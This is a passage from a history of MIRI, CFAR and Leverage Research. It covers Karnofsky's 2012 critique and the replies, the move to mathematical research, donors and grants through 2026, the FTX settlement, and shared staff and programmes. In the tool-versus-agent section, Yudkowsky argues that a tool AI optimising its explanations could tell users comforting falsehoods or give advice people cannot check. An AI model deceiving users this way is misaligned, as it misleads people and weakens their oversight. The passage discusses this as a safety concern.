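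Muehlhauser accepted that the task was this hard and added further ways it could go wrong. But he argued that not trying would be worse, because a powerful AI built without such work would almost certainly be unsafe. In a separate reply, Yudkowsky said that a proof was never meant to guarantee safety. He thought a machine that rewrote itself would certainly go wrong without a proof, but might work with one if its designers had proved the right thing. He also asked how Karnofsky could be so confident that a hundred experts would miss something, since human values are complicated but not infinitely so. This is a fair challenge to the figure of 90 percent, but it does not remove the underlying worry that the designers would have only one attempt.

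### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. His example was Google Maps, which compares possible routes and displays the best one, but does not drive the car. He called such a program a tool, as opposed to an agent that acts by itself. Both start with the same calculation:

1. Given the data D, find the action A that would do most to increase some quantity P.
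2. A tool then explains A to the user, while an agent carries out A.

Programmers can normally separate the two steps, so Karnofsky expected that they could build even a very intelligent system as a tool. The tool would not try to deceive anyone, because it would not be instructed to increase P in the world. People could use it to study the safety of agents, and it might make all the institute's earlier theory unnecessary. He complained that the institute had published almost nothing on this possibility and had assumed that a powerful AI would be an agent.

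Yudkowsky answered that "explain the plan to the user" is simple to say in English, but a designer has to specify mathematically what counts as a good explanation. A program that chooses its words for their effect on the user is already influencing a person, and may do so badly. If it aimed to leave the user happy, for instance, it could tell a comforting falsehood. Even an honest explanation may be impossible to check. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, people may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. Designing a safe tool would therefore take the same expertise as designing a safe agent, although Yudkowsky granted that designers could skip one part of the work if the system did not rewrite itself.

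He thought it unfair to treat the omission as negligence. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, had not seen tool AI as the obvious solution, and other prominent thinkers each favoured something different. He also pointed out that much ordinary software acts without human approval, from the stability control in a car to programs that trade shares in fractions of a second. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator described giving programs this power in stages. Once a program answered a question reliably, the administrator let it act on the answer, to avoid having to do so by hand.

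Muehlhauser applied the point to competition between research teams. He argued that because agents are useful, a seventh team could build one and cause a disaster even if six careful teams built only tools. Karnofsky had foreseen this argument. He wrote that a team rushing to build an agent to gain power would be ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore a theory of safe AI too. In that case the world would need security measures against reckless builders. Muehlhauser's example shows that tools alone would not make the world safe, but the institute's theory would help against the seventh team only if that team used it or somebody else had already built a safe AI able to stop it. The second possibility requires a careful group to finish first, which Shane Legg had told Yudkowsky was unlikely.

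### Would the theory matter at all?

In his third objection, Karnofsky doubted that the institute's reasoning about agents, even if sound, would apply to the AI that people eventually built. More limited programs might first change the world so much that work done in 2012 would be useless. The distinction between "intelligent" and "Friendly" might also disappear in practice. Programmers judged Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by how well it helped people, so they were making it more capable and more helpful at the same time. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the institute's distinction would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical.

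Muehlhauser replied that the institute's case needed fewer assumptions than it seemed to. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people like, and that research could improve the odds of a good outcome. The research should start early because it may take a long time and the change could come quickly. This could happen even if no machine ever improved itself, because people might already have enough computers to run billions of copies of the software as soon as it existed. On this view, the institute had to train specialists who could judge which research was still relevant as the technology developed, but it did not have to predict how anyone would build AI.

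Karnofsky conceded that his criticisms had less force against this broader mission, but he argued that donors would need much stronger reasons to trust the people pursuing it. Donors can check whether a group has completed a narrow task, but they have little to check when a group promises to do whatever reduces the risk. He did not think the institute's best-known achievements, Yudkowsky's essays, his Harry Potter story and the Summit, were enough to justify that trust.

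### Doubts about the organisation

The rest of the critique was about competence. Karnofsky had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but he did not think they showed that Yudkowsky was unusually rational, any more than good essays about basketball would show that their author could play. He thought the best evidence would be the kind of achievement he had looked for in 2011 and not found. He had found no statement by Thiel or Ray Kurzweil endorsing the institute's specific views, and from hearing them speak he suspected that both disagreed with it. He feared that staff who believed in their own superior reasoning would blame other people's irrationality when an argument failed to persuade them, and would hire those who already agreed with the staff.

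Muehlhauser conceded that the institute had not tried very hard to win endorsements and that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He disputed that success was a good measure of rationality, citing psychological research in which rationality predicted success only weakly. Karnofsky believed the link was strong among people with the advantages that the institute's supporters had. He had also complained that staff spent most of their time on things other than AI theory. Muehlhauser replied that a proper research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year, so the institute had first needed to find donors and mathematicians, and had used LessWrong and the Summit to do so.

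In comments on Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser, who had no management experience, wrote that he had solved almost every problem by reading expert advice, consulting people who had dealt with it before and doing what they said. When he telephoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either. One commenter, who had seen similar troubles at branches of the Wikimedia movement, called this normal for small charities. That may be so, but the institute had taken more than ten years to apply standard advice about running a nonprofit, and it was preparing to help launch a school of practical rationality.

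Some supporters argued that the stakes were high enough to justify a donation even if the institute had only a tiny chance of success. Karnofsky rejected this as a form of "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which someone extracts money by promising an enormous reward that is almost certainly imaginary. The institute's leaders did not defend the argument either, and Muehlhauser maintained that the chance was not tiny. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money into a fund for future use instead of giving it to the institute for the time being. Muehlhauser replied that reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it, because it had already built up supporters and experience.

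Karnofsky had hoped that new arguments would change his mind, that the institute would improve, or that its donors would give elsewhere. Both he and Muehlhauser said the institute was already improving. Karnofsky later co-founded Open Philanthropy, which began to fund the institute in 2016.

### The Summit, the new name and the turn to mathematics

The institute had begun to narrow its work before the critique appeared. In its 2011 plan, it proposed handing rationality training to others, but it also made the Summit one of its main priorities for 2011 and 2012 and expected the conference to grow. Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that runs courses on new technology, announced on 6 December 2012 that it had acquired the Summit. The sale partly addressed Karnofsky's complaint about how the staff used their time, though the timing does not prove that he caused it. Some supporters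 worried that the new owner would pay less attention to the distant future. Michael Anissimov, who had long handled the institute's publicity, left in January 2013.

Research was already taking the conference's place. In November 2012 the institute held its first Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection, where researchers spent a week on how an AI could reason reliably under uncertainty. "Reflection" means a system's reasoning about itself, which was central to the old question of how a machine could rewrite its own program while keeping its goals. Further mathematical workshops followed.

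On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The new name dropped "Singularity", which people associated with predictions about technology in general. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), the web page that introduced that plan, now has a note saying it is obsolete and referring readers to the priorities for 2013.

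MIRI still did some work besides research. During 2013 and 2014 it published 75 interviews with experts on AI and related subjects, until Muehlhauser decided that they were yielding diminishing returns. Its revised mission statement put research first, but still included raising awareness and advising leaders and the public. The last item was to build, "as necessary", a smarter-than-human intelligence "with humane, stable goals". MIRI therefore kept open the possibility of building such a machine itself, ten years after Yudkowsky decided that he did not know how to do so safely.

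## The donors they shared, from Thiel's first gift to 2026

Until about 2015, the Singularity Institute and Leverage relied heavily on a few people who had made fortunes in technology companies. Professional grantmakers then became main funders of MIRI and CFAR, and people who had grown rich from cryptocurrency gave MIRI several of its largest gifts. Of the major donors, only Jaan Tallinn appears to have funded all three organisations. His money reached CFAR through Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and was legally a project of CFAR.

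### Thiel and Tallinn

Peter Thiel's first known support for the Singularity Institute was an offer to match donations in the winter of 2005–2006. His foundation gave a total of $1,627,000, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which lists donors who have given at least $5,000 and wish to be named. Spread over ten years, that is about $163,000 a year, a little under a fifth of the institute's 2010 revenue. Thiel remained an important funder until 2015. MIRI now lists the Thiel Foundation as a past contributor, meaning that it has given less than $500 in the last five years, so its support had ended or nearly ended by spring 2021.

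Thiel's reasons for giving are harder to establish. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky looked for a statement by Thiel endorsing the institute's particular views on AI and found none. For Leverage, the evidence is mostly about what Geoff Anders offered. Laurenson reports that Thiel gave Leverage hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that Anders had to consider what Silicon Valley funders could expect in return from a nonprofit doing philosophical research. Anders knew that many venture capitalists thought companies won by having the best people. Paradigm Academy, set up in 2015, was supposed to train such people and take a share of their later income. In 2017 Anders promised Thiel ten "masters" of their disciplines within three years. Thiel may well have wanted exceptional talent, but Anders's pitch is weak evidence that this was why he gave.

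Support from Luke Nosek, who founded PayPal with Thiel and others, remains unconfirmed. He is not on MIRI's donor list, but he may still have given, because the list omits small donors and anyone who prefers privacy.

Tallinn's motives are clearer. After finding nobody who could rebut MIRI's argument about AI, he co-founded two existential-risk organisations, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He has given MIRI $1,631,447 directly, almost exactly as much as Thiel has. His first $100,000 for Leverage followed a pitch from Anders about human behaviour, not AI.

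These were large gifts for an organisation of Leverage's size. *Leverage Research: reviewing the basic facts*, an August 2018 post on the EA Forum, reports that Leverage spent $2.02 million in 2012–2016, or $404,000 a year on average. A sister body, the Institute for Philosophical Research, spent another $310,000, bringing the combined average to $466,000 a year. Tallinn's $100,000 would have paid for about three months of Leverage's work at the average rate, and probably for longer at the start, when the group was smaller. If "hundreds of thousands" means between $200,000 and $1 million, Thiel's gifts equalled 9 to 43 percent of what the two bodies spent in those five years, so more than half must have come from other sources.

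The same post estimates that Leverage had used over 100 person-years of work since 2011, or about 13 people at a time. By that estimate, each person-year cost roughly $35,000, including rent and other expenses, though the periods do not match exactly. This is close to the $36,000 salary Anna Salamon earned at the Singularity Institute in 2011. A donor with a few hundred thousand dollars could fund a good part of either organisation for a year.

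### MetaMed

Thiel and Tallinn also backed MetaMed, a company that employed people from the same circle. Michael Vassar, the president of the Singularity Institute until 2012, formally started it in August of that year, according to HealthWorks Collective. A client with a difficult illness could hire a MetaMed team to study their medical history, metabolism and genes, search the current scientific literature and suggest what to try.

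Constantin writes in *Personalized Medicine For Real* that the idea for MetaMed came from cases of scientifically trained people working out treatments for themselves or their families. The physicist Leo Szilard designed the radiation therapy for his own bladder cancer, and the computer scientist Matt Might analysed his son's genome to find a cure for the boy's rare disorder. MetaMed's founders wanted to do the same for people without that training. Like the group Vassar had planned for questions such as diet, MetaMed was based on the premise that good general reasoners can improve on specialists. The examples do not show how often such research succeeds, because the failures rarely become well known.

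In VentureBeat's *Peter Thiel-backed MetaMed brings personalized health care to the 1 percent* (2013), Vassar says he hopes to "humiliate" the American medical system into improving. The article says Thiel provided all $500,000 of the starting money. The Next Web's *Peter Thiel-backed MetaMed thinks you should have your own on-demand medical research* (2013) describes a $500,000 round that Thiel led, which may have included other investors, so his share is uncertain.

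MetaMed's *Our scientists, doctors & researchers* (2013) lists Tallinn as chairman and Zvi Mowshowitz, a former champion of the card game Magic: The Gathering, as chief executive. Vassar was chief science officer, Alyssa Vance was president, and Sarah Constantin was one of the researchers. The company had about twenty people. MIRI's donor list includes $25,010 from Mowshowitz and $10,035 from Constantin and Andrew Rettek together. The gifts are undated, so they may be unrelated to MetaMed's wages.

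### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy changed the scale of the funding. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) gives the sums for four of its grants to MIRI:

- $3,750,000 in 2017, over three years
- $150,000 for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work
- $2,652,500 in 2019, over two years
- $7,703,750 in 2020

These Open Philanthropy grants total $14,256,250. The 2020 grant alone was nearly five times everything the Thiel Foundation gave MIRI. MIRI credits Open Philanthropy with a total of $15,925,143. The difference of about $1.7 million presumably includes its first support in 2016.

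Open Philanthropy's stated purpose was to reduce the risks from advanced AI, although it saw arguments for and against supporting MIRI. A "committee for effective altruism support", rather than one staff member, set the size of the 2019 grant by combining its members' judgements. The exact amount is hard to interpret because members could favour the same sum for different reasons. Open Philanthropy added more money to the grant in November 2019.

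Open Philanthropy gave CFAR seven grants totalling $4,314,000, which it files under building the capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks. Three grants for general support account for $2,410,000, and the other $1,904,000 paid for two summer programmes, SPARC and the European Summer Program on Rationality. The focus area fits Open Philanthropy's view in 2016, when it wrote that it valued CFAR's workshops mainly for bringing people into effective altruism.

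A 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy may help explain why so much went to the camps. Open Philanthropy asked people it considered to be doing good work in its priority areas what had influenced them, and gave more weight to those whose work it expected to matter most. It then divided each organisation's cost by the influence that people reported. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (Habryka, 2024) reproduces some of the results, in which a point of influence cost $9 through SPARC, $46 through LessWrong and $273 through CFAR. The calculation left out the value of volunteers' time, and volunteers did most of the work at SPARC. The survey also covered only people whose careers had turned out as the funder hoped. Still, CFAR's last general support grant was $375,000 in 2020, while SPARC received $700,000 in 2022.

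Habryka, who runs Lightcone, describes a later and much sharper change. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, funds most of what Open Philanthropy recommends. By late 2024 it had stopped accepting recommendations for groups that did "rationality community building", even if this was only a small part of their work. Habryka attributes the decision to concern for Moskovitz's reputation, and says that most of Open Philanthropy's staff working on AI safety still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. He wrote this while asking readers for money, so he had a reason to present the decision as unrelated to the quality of Lightcone's work.

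### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where he delegates much of the choice of grants. Once or twice a year, a changing group of "recommenders", usually people he respects, evaluates applications. Algorithms then combine their opinions into proposed grants. Lightcone helped build the software, which SFF and two other grant programmes used to distribute more than $100 million in five years.

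MIRI lists $3,372,000 from SFF. Adding the money Tallinn gave directly shows the most he can have contributed through these two routes:

$1,631,447 + $3,372,000 = $5,003,447

Tallinn's real share is probably smaller. SFF also distributes money from other donors, and MIRI's totals include matching funds, which someone else gave because a donor did. Matching also means that one payment might appear under two names, so adding up the whole list would exaggerate MIRI's income. However, the sum leaves out any of Tallinn's money that may have reached MIRI through another organisation.

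SFF also supported Leverage, but on a much smaller scale. The EA Forum's page on Leverage lists a total of $80,000 as of June 2022, three years after Anders dissolved the original project. SFF later helped pay for Laurenson's investigation of Leverage, as she discloses at the start of her article.

### Cryptocurrency

Five of the twelve largest contributors listed in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* made their money in or around cryptocurrency. Vitalik Buterin, who invented the Ethereum network, has given $5,411,216, and Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar currency systems, has given $773,137. The other three are unnamed investors in Ethereum's currency. One gave in 2017, another in 2018 and 2021, and the third in 2026.

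MIRI says only that each anonymous donor gave at least $500,000, but the order of its contributor list may indicate more. All the contributors whose totals are public appear from largest to smallest. If the anonymous donors follow the same order, the investor who donated in 2018 and 2021 gave more than Open Philanthropy's $15.9 million. That would help explain why MIRI's tax return shows $25.8 million in contributions for 2021.

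Some of this wealth came from within the community. Habryka writes that LessWrong took an early interest in cryptocurrency and that many of its readers got rich by acting on what they read there. Cryptocurrency donors could give large amounts without an application, a committee or a published explanation, and MIRI's pages give no reasons for Buterin's gifts or the anonymous ones. The income was irregular. MIRI says it has received substantial cryptocurrency donations in boom years, and it thinks falling prices in late 2025 may have reduced giving.

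### The FTX money

Cryptocurrency also brought CFAR into a lawsuit. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder gave heavily to effective altruist causes, granted Lightcone about $4 million in 2022. Habryka wrote in an EA Forum comment that Lightcone had spent almost all of it by the time FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, mainly on offices, LessWrong and a related forum for AI alignment research. FTX had also paid a $1 million deposit for Lightcone to an escrow company, which holds money for the parties to a sale. The company was due to return the deposit just as FTX collapsed, and Habryka says that Lightcone never owned the money.

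When a company goes bankrupt, the people winding it up can sometimes reclaim payments it made beforehand and share the money among its creditors. These clawbacks can apply even if the recipient did nothing wrong and has already spent the money. FTX's representatives addressed their demands to CFAR because Lightcone was legally one of its projects. Lightcone offered about $700,000, or 17.5 percent of the grants. FTX's representatives rejected the offer without making a counter-offer and filed a complaint for about $5 million, including the deposit.

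Other forum users asked why Lightcone had not returned the money, as two linked effective altruist charities had done with everything they received from FTX in 2022. Habryka replied that Lightcone had run out of cash by early 2023. He had asked Open Philanthropy for money to repay FTX's creditors, and it had declined. He admitted that he had ignored some of the estate's messages on the advice of several lawyers, and said he had come to think that ignoring them was a mistake. He also argued that bankruptcy law treats charities too harshly. One user answered that the charity had at least got some use from the money, while FTX's victims had got nothing, and that a strong exemption for charities would encourage failing companies to give away what they owed.

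Lightcone eventually settled for $1.7 million, about 43 percent of the grants, and spent roughly another 15 percent on legal fees. Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation supplied the settlement money, of which $1.29 million was an advance on future grants and $410,000 was in effect a gift. Tallinn would pay only half of any future grant that SFF recommended for Lightcone until the withheld halves covered the advance, which would take $2.58 million in recommended grants.

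### MIRI's 2025 fundraiser and the gifts of 2026

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1,802,437 from about 350 donors, plus $1.6 million in matching money from SFF. The $3.4 million total was 57 percent of the target, but the best result of any MIRI fundraiser. More than two-thirds of the donations arrived on or after 25 December, including $582,427 on 31 December. The 195 new donors outnumbered the 155 returning ones, but the returning donors gave 62 percent of the money.

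In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to bring the fundraiser up to its target, and soon afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. The anonymous donor may be the Ethereum investor whom MIRI lists for 2026, but MIRI does not say so. Together with the money already raised, the two gifts came to about $16.3 million, enough for two and a half years at MIRI's 2024 rate of spending. MIRI says its reserves roughly tripled.

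### The gifts side by side

In this table, "documented" means that the payment appears in a published list of gifts or grants, or in a press report from the time. "Reported by a participant" means that the figure comes only from people involved. For Leverage, these were the people who spoke to Laurenson, including Anders.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Years | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
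| Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute, later MIRI | $1,627,000 | About 2006–2015 | MIRI | Documented |
| Peter Thiel | Leverage | "Hundreds of thousands" of dollars | After Tallinn's first gift | Laurenson | Reported by a participant |
| Peter Thiel | MetaMed (investment) | Up to $500,000 | 2012–2013 | The Next Web | Documented |
| Luke Nosek | None established | Unknown | Unknown | No entry in the list by MIRI | Unconfirmed |
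| Jaan Tallinn | MIRI | $1,631,447 | Up to April 2026 | MIRI | Documented |
| Jaan Tallinn | Leverage | $100,000 | About 2011 | Laurenson | Reported by a participant |
| Jaan Tallinn and SFF's parent | Lightcone, for the FTX settlement | $1.7 million, mostly an advance | By 2024 | Habryka | Reported by a participant |
| Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $15,925,143 | From 2016 | MIRI | Documented |
| Open Philanthropy | CFAR | $4,314,000 | 2016–2022 | Open Philanthropy | Documented |
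| SFF | MIRI | $3,372,000 | Up to April 2026 | MIRI | Documented |
| SFF | Leverage | $80,000 | Up to June 2022 | EA Forum | Documented |
| Vitalik Buterin | MIRI | $5,411,216 | Up to April 2026 | MIRI | Documented |
| Vitalik Buterin | Lightcone | $1,000,000 | 2023 | Habryka | Reported by a participant |
| Anonymous Ethereum investor | MIRI | At least $500,000 | 2017 | MIRI | Documented |
| A different Ethereum investor | MIRI | At least $500,000 | 2018 and 2021 | MIRI | Documented |
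| A third Ethereum investor | MIRI | At least $500,000 | 2026 | MIRI | Documented |
| Anonymous donor, possibly the third investor | MIRI | $2.9 million | 2026 | MIRI | Documented |
| Dustin Moskovitz | MIRI | $10 million | 2026 | MIRI | Documented |
| FTX | Lightcone, through CFAR | About $4 million | 2022 | Habryka | Reported by a participant |

### Did shared donors mean shared control?

A gift to an American nonprofit does not buy a share in it, and its board has the legal power to direct it. Some people still suspect, because of the overlap in the table, that a few rich men ran the three organisations from behind the scenes. The joke that named Thiel as the patron of Leverage's mind-control experiments is an extreme version of this suspicion. Thiel was formally an adviser to the Singularity Institute, but the institute had hardly ever consulted its advisers. Tallinn had real authority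 as chairman of the board at MetaMed, a separate company.

The grant terms also left the recipients a good deal of freedom. About 99 percent of the money in Open Philanthropy's four listed grants to MIRI was for general support, which MIRI could spend as it thought best. For CFAR the share was 56 percent. But an organisation that hopes for another grant has a reason to please the funder even when the current grant has no conditions, and published terms cannot show how often recipients acted on that reason.

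At Leverage, a donor does seem to have changed the work itself. Laurenson describes an unnamed funder interested in esoteric subjects such as energy healing. In 2015 he persuaded several members to come to one of his houses and meet the founder of an energy healing school. Some of them then enrolled in the school's two-year programme, which cost about $10,000 each. Leverage or a funder paid part of the cost for some. In 2017 the same funder sent Leverage a practitioner of bodywork, a touch-based method that became a major part of its psychology programme. Laurenson adds that bodywork quickly impressed funders, so slowing the research for safety might have put funding at risk.

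Her account relies largely on the memories of former staff, though professional fact-checkers reviewed it. It describes a donor introducing people and ideas, which Leverage's members chose to take up, many after initial scepticism. It does not show him giving orders or suggest that he had a similar role at MIRI or CFAR. Leverage Research (2023) says that donors who believed in its work gave it the freedom to explore less conventional subjects. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a donor who likes unconventional research can encourage it just by funding it.

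Donors also exercised power by withdrawing their money. Lightcone's yearly budget fell from about $8 million to $3 million after FTX collapsed and other funding shrank. Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, then stopped funding rationality groups, which closed off one of Lightcone's main sources of money. But the large donors did not act together. SFF kept supporting Lightcone, and Buterin and McCaleb each gave it $1 million in 2023. Tallinn helped with the FTX settlement after Open Philanthropy declined to. Moskovitz later gave MIRI the $10 million.

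SFF is the best example of how close the donors and recipients were. Tallinn chose people he respected to recommend grants, and about half of them usually had to stay out of decisions on Lightcone, often because they were friends with its staff. The rule limited favouritism and, according to Habryka, cost Lightcone money. But it could not correct for beliefs that nearly everyone involved shared. If the recommenders all thought AI was the greatest danger facing humanity, excluding the applicant's friends would still leave no sceptics.

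Shared beliefs explain the pattern of giving better than central control does. Tallinn examined the Singularity Institute's argument before he supported it, and Nevin Freeman was giving away half his salary for work on AI before he met Anders. Leverage ruled out work on AI while MIRI devoted itself to the subject, which would be odd if their common donors had been directing all three organisations. The donors did largely decide how big each organisation could become, and this has not changed much since Thiel's first gifts. The 350 people who gave to MIRI's most successful fundraiser together contributed less than a fifth of what Moskovitz gave a few weeks later.

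## 2011–2016: Shared staff, houses and events

### People who moved between the organisations

MIRI, CFAR and Leverage were linked day to day by people who moved between them, taught at each other's events, shared houses or dated. MIRI and CFAR were close from the start, while Leverage's ties to both were mainly through individuals. Leverage's closest partner was the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a UK-based charity that supports the effective altruism movement.

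CFAR grew out of the Singularity Institute and later ran a summer fellows programme for MIRI. LessWrong also moved from MIRI to CFAR's legal umbrella when a new team rebuilt the site, as a member of that team explained in the comments on the 2018 EA Forum post *Leverage Research: reviewing the basic facts*.

Nevin Freeman took a more roundabout route to Leverage. According to Laurenson, he was studying for a master's degree in transportation engineering, hoping to do something about climate change, when an article on the environmental website TreeHugger led him to LessWrong, and from there to his fellowship at the Singularity Institute. His later move to Leverage was not arranged between the two organisations. He had joined a community where people who wanted to improve the world often met others with plans for doing so.

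Anders and some of his Leverage colleagues taught at early CFAR workshops, where they presented a version of goal factoring, an exercise that CFAR staff say they developed separately. By 2018 Anders was describing CFAR as Leverage's largest competitor for talent within effective altruism, though he said the two had not competed much in practice.

| Person | Roles | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Salamon | Singularity Institute researcher, then a founder of CFAR | Institute from 2008; CFAR from 2012 |
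| Jasen Murray | Head of the institute's visiting fellows programme, then Leverage | Leverage by January 2012 |
| Justin Shovelain | Visiting fellow at the institute, then Leverage | Leverage by January 2012 |
| Nevin Freeman | Visiting fellow at the institute, then Leverage | One of Leverage's first five members |
| Matthew Fallshaw | Director of MIRI; board member of Paradigm Academy | MIRI 2014–2017 |
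| Tyler Alterman | CEA employee living in Leverage's building, then Leverage | Moved in during 2014 |
| Oliver Habryka | Leverage intern and CEA employee, later head of LessWrong | At CEA in 2015 |
| Peter Buckley | CEA employee, then an organiser of Paradigm Academy's EA Summit | CEA 2015; Summit 2018 |
| Larissa Hesketh-Rowe | Head of CEA, then Leverage | CEA 2018; Leverage 2019 |

Leverage and Paradigm Academy were less separate than Anders suggested in 2018. When a forum user asked how the two were related, he compared them to MIRI and CFAR, which had also begun as one organisation and still coordinated closely. But MIRI and CFAR had separate leaders by then, while Anders was running both Leverage and Paradigm. Another user checked LinkedIn and found that at least 11 of Paradigm's 13 listed staff had worked for Leverage or its allies.

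### The EA Summits

In 2013 Leverage invited effective altruists to a conference at its house in Oakland. Laurenson calls it the movement's first community conference and describes a promotional video showing sparsely furnished rooms full of whiteboards. Peter Thiel and Holden Karnofsky both appear in the video. Karnofsky had advised donors a year earlier against giving to the Singularity Institute. The philosopher Peter Singer, who had given a widely watched talk on effective altruism that year, joined the conference by video link.

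Leverage held a second EA Summit in 2014, along with a week-long retreat for the movement's leaders. It also founded THINK, an early network of local and student groups, and ran it from 2012 to 2014. A former student volunteer recalled in the 2018 thread that Leverage's part in THINK was "professional and thoughtful", though the strategy had not been very effective.

Leverage was devoted to psychology, but it took on this work because its leaders had decided that other groups would not put enough effort into making the movement grow, according to an account Hesketh-Rowe wrote for Leverage in 2019. Those groups worried that rapid growth would damage the movement's reputation or dilute its ideas, and people at Leverage thought these fears were exaggerated. After some clumsy attempts to coordinate, Leverage stopped trying to settle the disagreement, ran its own conferences and allied itself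 with people who wanted growth. Hesketh-Rowe calls this "unilateral action" and says Leverage should have kept talking. She had not worked there at the time, so she was passing on the organisation's later judgement.

Accounts of how the Summits relate to EA Global, now the movement's main conference series, differ mostly in wording. All three fit a sequence in which Leverage ran the first two conferences and CEA ran the third under a new name. Laurenson writes that Leverage created EA Global in 2013, applying the later name to the earlier event. Anders says that Leverage handed the EA Summit series to CEA, which renamed it. In *Mistakes we’ve made*, a public list of its own failings, CEA says it took over the series from Leverage in 2015 and "expanded and turned" the Summits into EA Global. Anders's wording gives Leverage more of the credit than CEA's does. Leverage also helped with the first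 few EA Global conferences and lent CEA space to work on them, so the handover was gradual.

The conferences later became Leverage's main defence against the charge that it had achieved little. In 2018 Anders argued that even if critics counted its research as worth nothing, Leverage's work for the movement alone would compare well with that of an average charity. One reader replied that he also had to subtract what his staff would have done elsewhere. The reader guessed that Leverage had spent about three of its hundred person-years on building the movement. On that estimate, the reader argued, Leverage had taken more from the movement than it gave if more than 3 percent of its staff would otherwise have worked for other effective altruist organisations.

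That conclusion depends on a year of work being equally valuable everywhere. A few months spent starting the movement's first conference may have been worth many ordinary years in an office, in which case the break-even point is much higher than 3 percent. The reader also did not think the research was worthless. But the objection is right that Leverage's recruiting had a real drawback, because its neighbours wanted people from the same small pool of able candidates.

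Paradigm Academy revived the EA Summit in August 2018. A week beforehand, an anonymous user published the "basic facts" about Leverage to help people decide whether to go. Julia Wise, CEA's community liaison, commented that CEA was not organising the event but supported efforts to build the community. CEA has since said that it was one of the Summit's fiscal sponsors. Tara MacAulay, who had stepped down as CEA's chief executive about nine months earlier, also gave her own money. She wrote that she had found a Paradigm training weekend surprisingly useful, perhaps more useful than a CFAR workshop. She still did not think Leverage or Paradigm was a good use of the movement's money or time, but she considered the hostility towards them unwarranted.

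### The Pareto Fellowship

The most troubled joint project was the Pareto Fellowship, which CEA sponsored in the summer of 2016 to help promising students and people early in their careers build skills and contacts. Two of CEA's American staff ran it. About twenty fellows, most of undergraduate age, stayed in Leverage's building for around three months. They took courses, then worked on a project with a mentor. Leverage and Paradigm supplied much of the teaching, and CFAR and 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, provided shortened workshops.

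One applicant complained about the interview in the 2018 thread, writing from notes made straight after the call. According to the applicant, the two interviewers began by asking what the applicant would do if Peter Singer presented a great argument for an effective but socially unacceptable action, without saying what the argument or the action was. They then spent about 25 minutes teaching "belief reporting", one of Leverage's introspection techniques, and had the applicant try it by completing sentences.

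In the second half, the interviewers asked the applicant to use "system one", or fast, intuitive thinking, to say what would happen to humanity, speaking freely even if the answer was incoherent. The applicant expected to talk for five minutes and then discuss the answer, but the interviewers let the applicant talk for perhaps half an hour, asked nothing further and ended the call. The applicant felt "humiliated and manipulated".

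A second applicant confirmed the belief-reporting exercise, calling it "supremely disconcerting", and argued that it was insensitive to demand such openness from people trying to make a good professional impression. When somebody suggested that applicants could have refused, the reply was that people who need money will sometimes do humiliating things for those who offer it.

Two accounts are too few to show how most applicants felt, but they describe the same procedure, and neither organisation has disputed them. CEA accepts that some applicants found the interviews unprofessional and deeply uncomfortable. Hesketh-Rowe apologised more generally for Leverage staff asking "weird and probing questions", and recognised that these could feel especially unsafe in an interview.

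Beth Barnes, one of the fellows, wrote that she and perhaps most of the others did not know Leverage was involved until they arrived. She thought the programme included a good deal of psychological and social experimentation to which they had not given informed consent. CEA says the programme differed from what it had told applicants partly because of tensions between different parts of the charity. Its leaders were not following the American staff's work closely and, by CEA's own account, should have stepped in sooner.

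CEA reports that the fellows generally rated Leverage's teaching well on feedback forms, although some were uncomfortable with how much of it there was. Jordan Alexander, who was about to start university, remembered the summer warmly for its intellectual freedom and lasting friendships. A talk with Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, persuaded Alexander to try AI safety research. Barnes thought most fellows had found the programme useful in some ways but "weird and sketchy" in others. Several went on to work for Leverage, and the summer felt to her "like a bit of a recruiting drive".

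The good ratings deserve some weight because they come from people who completed the courses. However, they exclude anyone who left because the interview put them off. The fellows were also young, and some may have hoped for jobs with the people who would read their answers.

CEA also discloses that an unnamed staff member leading the programme appeared to be planning a romantic relationship with a fellow during the fellowship. CEA calls this unwise because of the difference in power. It says it knows of no resulting harm and that the conduct did not break its formal policy, which it has since strengthened. CEA ended the fellowship after one summer. It then publicly promised a detailed review, although the staff involved had already left, but never produced one. It now says that making the promise and failing to keep it were both mistakes.

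### Living, working and dating in one circle

The organisations did much of their recruiting through events and shared houses rather than advertisements and interviews. Emily Crotteau, a mathematics and biology graduate, discovered the rationalist community through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story and volunteered at EA Global in 2015, where several organisations tried to hire her. She told Laurenson that she chose Leverage because it seemed the most intellectually disciplined. For her first month, she shared a room of bunk beds in Leverage's building with Tyler Alterman.

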